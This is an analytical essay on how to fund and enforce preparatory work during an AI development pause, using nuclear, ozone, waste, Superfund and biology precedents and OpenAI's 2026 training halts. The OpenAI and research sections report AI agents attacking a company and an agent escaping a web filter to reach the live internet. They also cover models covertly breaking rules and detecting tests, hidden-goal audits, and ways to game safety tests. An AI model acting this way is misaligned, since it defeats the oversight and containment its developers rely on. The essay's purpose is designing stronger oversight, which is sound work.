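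Congress spent $68.9 billion on this work from fiscal year 1996 to 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service. On average it gave 1.9% more than presidents requested, and the budget grew by 5.2% a year, about twice as fast as prices. Over much of the same period, American grants for epidemics and research on oil spills were shrinking.

The yearly certification probably explains part of the difference. Since 1996 the Secretaries of Energy and Defense have reported to the president each year on whether the arsenal is safe and reliable without nuclear tests, relying heavily on the directors of the weapons laboratories. If they couldn't certify the arsenal, they would have to advise whether to resume testing. Members of Congress who wanted to keep the moratorium therefore had as much reason to fund the laboratories as members who wanted strong weapons. Congress kept funding them even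 after 1999, when the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests.

The programme's beneficiaries were also concentrated and powerful. The three main laboratories are large employers in New Mexico and California, and the plants that make and service weapons are in Texas, Tennessee and other states. Pete Domenici, a senator from New Mexico, chaired the subcommittee that wrote the weapons budget for most of the period from 1995 to 2007. The armed forces depended on the weapons too. An AI safety institute has no such supporters, so Congress might ignore a bad report even if a pause included a similar certification.

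Work with less political support fared worse, even within the same set of promises. The Global Seismic Network has 152 stations that help detect secret nuclear tests. In 2009, one of the main types of instrument it relied on had been out of production for ten years. A 2004 report found that the supply of scientists trained to build such instruments "has dwindled to nearly zero". Tools for verifying an AI pause could be neglected in the same way if they shared a budget with something more senators cared about.

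One weakness of the certification is that the laboratories that receive the money also judge the weapons. A director has a reason to stress doubts about the weapons to get a new machine, or to play them down to please the president. AI evaluators would face the same temptations if they had to certify each year that a pause was still needed.

### Where American testing policy stands

President Trump put the moratorium in doubt in October 2025, when he told the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. Experts told Losey (2025, *Experts*) that if the United States resumed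 full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

No nuclear test explosions have followed. The 2027 budget request has no line for nuclear testing, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). On 30 September 2026 the government set off an underground blast in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve detection of small nuclear tests, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment with allegations that China is testing in secret.

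Department of Energy figures show that the US nuclear weapons budget rose from $19.3 billion in 2025 to $20.4 billion in 2026, plus $3.9 billion from a separate law. For 2027 the administration requested $27.4 billion, which is 35% more than the regular 2026 budget, or 13% more with the separate law included. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) puts the agency's total request at $32.8 billion, most of it for weapons.

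But the NNSA's task is changing. It told senators that it would no longer be solely a "scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons. The same request would cut the budget for cleaning up after past weapons production from $8.6 billion to $8.2 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*. Concentrated interests can thus protect a budget for decades even as its purpose changes.

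A pause treaty would offer safety advocates one chance to strike a similar bargain. It would also need the votes of 67 senators, and the last few to agree could demand concessions. Hawkish senators would probably ask for the ability to restart AI development quickly, and advocates would have to get alignment research and monitoring into the same package before the vote. The form of the promise also matters. Joe Biden, then a senator, argued in 1999 that a president's statement can't bind later presidents, but a condition in the Senate's resolution approving a treaty can. Even with a binding condition, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

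### Contributions every three years

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a fund that depends much less on any one legislature. Richer countries pay into this Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries pay for switching to other chemicals. The protocol's members have agreed on a new total for the fund about every three years since the early 1990s. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The fund also pays to reduce the gases that replaced these substances, many of which warm the climate.

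Before each round, an expert panel estimates how much the work will cost. For 2027–2029 it estimated between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the negotiations in Kigali. Early on 7 November the members settled on $695 million, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Only $360 million of that is new money, with the other $335 million left over from earlier rounds.

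The total is therefore between 41% and 57% of what the experts recommended. This could be a sign that support is fading after more than three decades, with most of the original problem solved. But the fund had $335 million unspent, and the Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate. The total may be low partly because projects had been slow to use the money they already had.

Donors have kept paying partly because stopping would give developing countries an excuse to keep producing the chemicals. The protocol acknowledges that these countries' ability to meet their obligations depends on the help. Donors also benefited because their companies sold the substitutes. An AI treaty could similarly make some members' duty to admit inspectors conditional on other members paying for the inspections. The risk is that a budget dispute in one country could then end inspections in another.

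The panel's estimate could be a safer model for an AI pause. If independent experts published the cost of preparation before every funding round, the public could see when a government chose to pay only half.

### The Nuclear Waste Fund

America's fund for disposing of used reactor fuel shows that a large balance can be almost useless. For three decades, utilities paid it a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity. They stopped in 2014, after a court ruled that the Energy Department could not justify charging for a disposal programme it had abandoned.

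The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* reports total income of $62.9 billion since 1983, more than half of it interest and other investment income. The department has spent $11.5 billion, unadjusted for inflation, and $51.4 billion remained at the end of fiscal 2025. That year the balance grew by about $1.9 billion, while the whole waste programme spent $22 million.

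The department can't use the fund unless Congress appropriates the money. Congress gave the department $12 million for oversight in each of 2024 and 2025, and the Department of Energy (2025) asked for the same amount for 2026. The oversight budget covers work such as guarding the Yucca Mountain site and auditing the accounts. The fund earns $12 million in less than two and a half days.

The drafters protected the money from the White House budget office, but the real danger was that Congress wouldn't release it. The office normally releases appropriated money to agencies in instalments, but OpenOMB's *Nuclear Waste Disposal* notes that money from this fund is exempt from that step. Congress kept control, and later budget rules gave it a reason to leave the money alone, because the fees made the deficit look smaller while spending them counted against yearly limits, as it did for the oil-spill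 fund. Still, the main obstacle was political. If Nevada had accepted the waste, Congress would probably have found a way to release the money.

Utilities sued the U.S. government because it never collected their spent nuclear fuel, and a 2024 audit put its remaining liability at $44.5 billion. The Energy Department could have prevented this failure but doesn't pay for it. The Treasury pays the claims from a general account, so they don't reduce the department's budget, according to the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion*.

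### Superfund

Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up abandoned toxic sites, could spend its money but lost its source of income. A 1980 law taxed crude oil and certain chemicals to pay for sites whose polluters had disappeared or gone bankrupt, and Congress later added a tax on large companies' profits. All three taxes expired on 31 December 1995. Republicans wanted to change the rules on who pays for a clean-up before renewing the taxes, and the two parties never agreed.

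Losing the levy had little effect at first because the fund had billions of dollars in reserve. By the end of 2003 the fund had nearly run out, and ordinary taxpayers were covering most of the cost. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that Congress's yearly funding, adjusted for inflation, fell from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013, and that the agency finished fewer clean-ups. A reserve can hide the loss of a levy for years, until few people remember why the levy existed.

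The Superfund tax on chemicals returned in July 2022 and the tax on oil in January 2023, after both had lapsed for about 27 years. Congress then cut the programme's regular budget from $1.28 billion in 2023 to $538 million in 2024, expecting the taxes to make up the difference. A levy for AI preparation could displace ordinary funding in the same way, so a pause law should set a minimum appropriation and require that the levy be added to it.

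### A levy compared with money set aside

A levy on AI companies is attractive because the industry that creates the risk would pay to reduce it, but a pause would shrink both the industry and the levy's revenue. The four largest technology companies planned up to $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, so a 0.1% levy would raise up to $740 million that year. If a pause cut that spending by 60%, the levy would raise up to $296 million.

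Suppose preparation costs $740 million a year and the pause lasts three years, so that the whole programme costs $2.22 billion. Ignoring interest, these are the sums available under different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Money available | Share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Levy starts with the pause | $888 million | 40% |
| Levy starts one year earlier | $1.63 billion | 73% |
| Levy starts two years earlier | $2.37 billion | 107% |
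| Government pays in the full cost at the start | $2.22 billion | 100% |

If a pause of T years cuts spending by a share c, the levy has to start c × T years beforehand to cover the cost. Here that is 0.6 × 3, or 1.8 years. A government that expects to pause AI in 2029 would need to start collecting in early 2027, before most voters had heard of the plan. It could instead raise the rate to 0.25% once the pause began, but the companies paying it would by then be losing money and blaming the government.

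A levy also gives companies a reason to lobby every year. At 0.1%, it would cost the four companies an average of $185 million each a year before a pause, more than the $100 million political campaign imagined earlier. An endowment would give them only one occasion to lobby, at the start, when public attention was highest. And an agency funded by the levy would receive more money if training resumed, which could affect its judgement about when a restart was safe.

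The drawback of setting money aside is the size of the first payment. Congress has given CAISI up to $10 million a year, and it would have to approve more than 200 times that amount at once. It would also have to estimate the cost before anyone had done the work. If the endowment proved too small, the trustees would have to ask for more after attention had faded.

Combining an endowment with a continuing levy would reduce both risks. By the earlier calculation, one year of the levy at the 2026 level of spending would endow CAISI's testing for ten years, and that money would be safe from later budget disputes if the trustees were outside the government. A continuing levy could pay for the rest. Its revenue would fall less during a pause if the government charged it on chips in use instead of on new spending, because most existing chips would still be running products. The levy should also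 have no expiry date of its own, because under the sample clause the ban could last until June 2032, and the licensing agency would need money after that.

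## Setting deliverables and enforcing them

An endowment could pay researchers for ten years without giving them any reason to finish. A pause law therefore also needs deliverables, which are defined pieces of preparation such as a working chip monitor or a set of safety tests. To be enforceable, each deliverable needs:

1. An owner, meaning one body with the staff, money and legal power to do the work.
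2. A date that leaves time for a second attempt.
3. A test run by outsiders who gain nothing from the result.
4. A consequence that follows automatically if the owner misses the date.

AI developers have already written parts of this list into their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, finds that these policies commonly include a timetable for evaluations, some form of internal and external oversight, and conditions for halting development. But the companies also plan to revise the policies periodically, so a company can change a test after failing it.

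The consequence for missing a deliverable is the hardest part to design. Withholding money from a late team delays it further. Extending the pause would reward people who never want a restart, and ending it would reward developers who want one immediately. Moving the task and its remaining budget to a second team is usually safer.

Congress imposed a stronger consequence in 1984, when it ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes by fixed dates. If the agency missed the final deadline, companies could no longer dispose on land of any waste that still lacked a standard. Companies that relied on landfills therefore wanted the standards on time, and the agency issued the last large group at the deadline in May 1990.

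The law should also specify in advance what happens when the work succeeds. Whaling scientists finished their method for setting catch limits, but governments declined to use it.

### Three pauses in biology

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off recombinant DNA experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, new toxins or genes from tumour viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

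NIH set up the committee that October. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the halt with containment rules. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required stronger laboratory barriers and bacteria less able to survive outside the lab. A few experiments remained off limits. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

At Asilomar, the scientists writing the rules also wanted to resume their experiments, so they had good reason to hurry. They also had reason to keep the subject narrow, and the organizers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda.

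The guidelines covered only federally funded laboratories. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, many of which would have extended the rules to companies. By then many scientists were lobbying against a law, and experts had concluded that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Senator Edward Kennedy abandoned his bill that September, and none of the others passed. NIH began to relax the guidelines the following year.

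Fear receded partly because evidence had come in, so the bills did not fail simply from neglect. But if worse evidence had emerged a few years later, private laboratories would still have had no binding national rules. The guidelines, which NIH finished while people were worried, are still in force.

The second pause began in October 2014, a few months after dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax. The White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Such work is often called gain-of-function research. The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten of them.

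The pause had no end date, but an advisory board was to study the risks and benefits, and the government would then adopt a policy. Consultants produced a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, and the board made its recommendations in May 2016. The health department published a review framework in December 2017 and lifted the pause the same day.

Under the framework, a panel in the health department reviewed risky proposals before the government funded them, but only if the funding agency referred them. The panel reviewed three projects in its first five years. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the framework did not clearly define which proposals agencies should refer, so nobody could be sure whether there were many more to review.

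The third pause had a deadline. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", at least until the White House science office replaced the existing policy. The office had 120 days to do so, until 2 September, but missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed the drafts as a contractor for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

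The science office approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the health department's emergency-preparedness agency. That was 321 days late. The order had assigned the task and set a deadline, but it included no penalty for missing it. The delay hurt virologists, whose work stayed suspended and who had no power to speed up the office.

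The suspension has now become a standing ban on federal funding for this research. The policy also requires independent assessments of some other projects, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that the policy restricts certain international projects and replaces a limited list of regulated pathogens with a judgement about what the research could lead to. Universities and other recipients have significant new duties to review, certify, monitor and report their work, according to Baer's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

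On the day the policy was released, NIH was still working out with other agencies how to implement it fully, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Infectious-disease experts said in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. If they are right, the policy meets the deliverable in the president's order but sets back part of the order's purpose.

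| Pause | How long work stopped | Main product | Time from start to product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 7 months | NIH guidelines | 23 months |
| Virus research funding, 2014 | 38 months | Review framework | 38 months |
| Virus research funding, 2025 | 14 months | Funding ban and new review rules | 14 months, with 4 allowed |

Each of the three pauses produced a set of rules, whereas the offshore drilling ban produced nothing for oil-spill research. A committee can write rules in a year or two, but an AI pause would also need new devices and scientific results, which are harder to schedule.

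### OpenAI's pauses of 2026

The closest AI cases are two short halts at OpenAI. In July 2026 its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards the company found early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run was still on hold at publication.

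During and after the halt, OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet and from other internal systems, and expanded its automatic monitoring. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

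Part of this monitoring relies on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including some from Anthropic, has shown that this reasoning does not always reveal a model's real motives.

OpenAI checked the work itself under its *Preparedness Framework*, in which an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August the company wrote only that it intended to involve outside organizations. It was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Most of the framework dated from 2023, so there may have been good reasons to revise it, but the company was changing the standards while its work was being checked against them.

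The second halt followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter for web addresses, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and later halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before resuming, it required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to make further attempts to break its own defences.

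OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision on the wider halt to 25 September, so most of the work may have stopped for only six days. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, when OpenAI said that it had tightened security and barred internet access during training (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Outsiders therefore had no chance before the restart to question whether OpenAI had met its conditions.

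On 16 November, 46 days after the restart, the company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the outside groups that would assess its safety work from inside (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days later, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against misuse after release.

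The two halts produced real engineering quickly because an idle training run is expensive and OpenAI could restart it only after doing the work. The same expense gave OpenAI an incentive to decide that the work was done. That incentive would be much stronger in a pause of several years, with competitors also waiting to restart.

### Belrose's objection

Deliverables are useful only if people can complete them during a pause. In 2023 Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit AI lab EleutherAI, argued that safety research would stall without new models to study, because engineers make a system safe by watching it fail, correcting it and trying again. A pause would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well.

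Belrose pointed to the years before 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on. They worked mostly on theory, and in Belrose's view they achieved very little and spread several misleading ideas. Belrose expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible speculation becomes accepted because nobody can test it. Governments might slow the work further by requiring approval for any safety research that could also make AI more capable.

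One reply is that researchers still understand existing models poorly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a model from the previous year, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code. The result surprised safety researchers, two years after Belrose had found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being much better aligned.

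In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model already on sale, reached its answers. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Improving the method would take years, and much of the work would not require a larger model.

Researchers have also changed how existing models behave. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that extra training had cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. However, o3 also became better at noticing that it was being tested, and some of the improvement may have come from that. The result is progress, but it also shows how hard it is to tell when such a problem is solved.

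A pause that began now would also freeze AI at a much higher level than GPT-4, so researchers would have more dangerous behaviour to study. Belrose, warning about overhang, observed that existing models would keep getting more capable as cheaper chips let them work longer on each problem. Those gains would also give safety researchers new material.

The events of 2026 support both sides. During its first halt, OpenAI kept its largest run on hold but continued its research for at least a few weeks, using smaller runs to study its models' behaviour and check its safeguards. It also moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first.

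But a capable agent in training discovered the gap in OpenAI's filter, and people might not have found it as soon. Sam Altman also said in August that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios. If some of these faults appear only in stronger models, nobody can study them while a pause stops those models from being built.

Belrose's objection is therefore weak for a short pause and gets stronger as the pause goes on. Suppose safety researchers have 100 important questions and can answer 60 of them with existing models. At 15 questions a year, they would run out of answerable questions after four years, and a longer pause would gain little. A government could then license one training run slightly above the limit, test whether the new methods still work, and decide whether to allow the next run.

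### Five deliverables for a three-year pause

The five deliverables below fit the earlier sample clause, in which a ban runs from July 2027 to June 2030 and an independent reviewer certifies the tests. All of them rely on existing models.

| Deliverable | Owner | Due | Outside test | If the owner misses the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware that detects secret training | Energy Department's weapons laboratories | 31 December 2028 | Find at least 16 of 20 disguised training runs in working data centres | Inspectors stay in every large data centre, at its operator's expense |
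| Outside testing capacity | CAISI | 30 June 2028 | Test three models at once within 60 days and find dangerous abilities planted in them | The reviewer spends the unused budget on other testers |
| A standard for safety cases | NIST | 31 December 2028 | Assessors using it find a false assumption in at least 16 of 20 faulty cases | A strict interim standard in the law takes effect |
| Audits for hidden goals | National Science Foundation, funding two rival teams | 31 December 2029 | Find planted goals in at least 16 of 20 altered models | The team that did better gets the other's remaining money |
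| Containment and emergency shutdown | Each developer | 31 December 2029 | Resist outside attackers and obey an unannounced order to halt | That company stays under the ban |

The detection hardware is due early because, in Gan's model, an agreement between rivals begins to fail after about a year and a half. Data centre operators would have a reason to help the laboratories finish the hardware, because they would not want to pay for resident inspectors.

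A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Airlines and nuclear plants already rely on similar documents. OpenAI wants this kind of documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". A common standard for safety cases would let an outsider reject a bad one.

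The audit test follows an experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could question the model but could not see its internal workings or training data.

The sample clause needs another paragraph on the containment test, so that one careless company can't delay the others. The ban can end early only if the remaining four tasks all succeed. If each has an 80% chance of finishing on time, and the chances are independent, all four will do so only 41% of the time. With two independent teams on each task, that rises to 85%. The real gain would be smaller, because teams often fail for the same reasons, but a second team also gives the reviewer another team to fund if one fails.

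### How to pass without doing the work

If a test is too small, a weak method can pass by luck. Suppose an auditing method finds only half of all hidden goals. If examiners plant three and require two, the method passes half the time, and a team allowed three attempts has an 88% chance of passing at least once. If examiners plant 20 and require 16, the same method passes less than 1% of the time, while a method that finds 90% of hidden goals still passes 96% of the time. The number of attempts should be limited whatever the test's size.

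The team could also get a perfect score by reporting a hidden goal in every model, so examiners would have to include unaltered models and count false alarms. They should keep the planted goals secret and use new kinds each time. Otherwise, researchers could build a method that recognizes only last year's examples.

A safety case can be thorough and still rely on a false assumption. OpenAI had a safety case for the run that went wrong in September. It relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. An assessor who checked only whether the argument followed from its assumptions would have approved it, so assessors need the right to test the assumptions.

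An owner can also meet a deliverable by narrowing what it covers. The 2017 virus framework provided for reviews of dangerous proposals but let the funding agencies decide which ones to send. An AI testing agency could report that it had examined every model referred to it, even if developers had referred only the harmless ones. To prevent this, examiners should select the cases themselves.

Outside oversight may exist in name only. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Researchers told NPR that the November programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had narrow assignments, only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's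 internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The programme is a pilot, and four groups with partial access can learn more than outsiders with none. Still, this programme would satisfy a law that required only "independent assessors". The failure of the fourth team in Anthropic's experiment suggests that auditors' access can determine whether they find anything.

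A board can have the same weakness. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, sees early signs that the non-profit body responsible for overseeing the company may lack the staff and access it needs, but acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public.

Examiners could list everything they asked to see, and the owner would have ten days to provide it or explain why not. The reviewer would publish each refusal, leaving out genuine secrets, and rule on it. If the owner still withheld something the examiners needed, the reviewer would record the test as failed, and the consequence in the table would follow.
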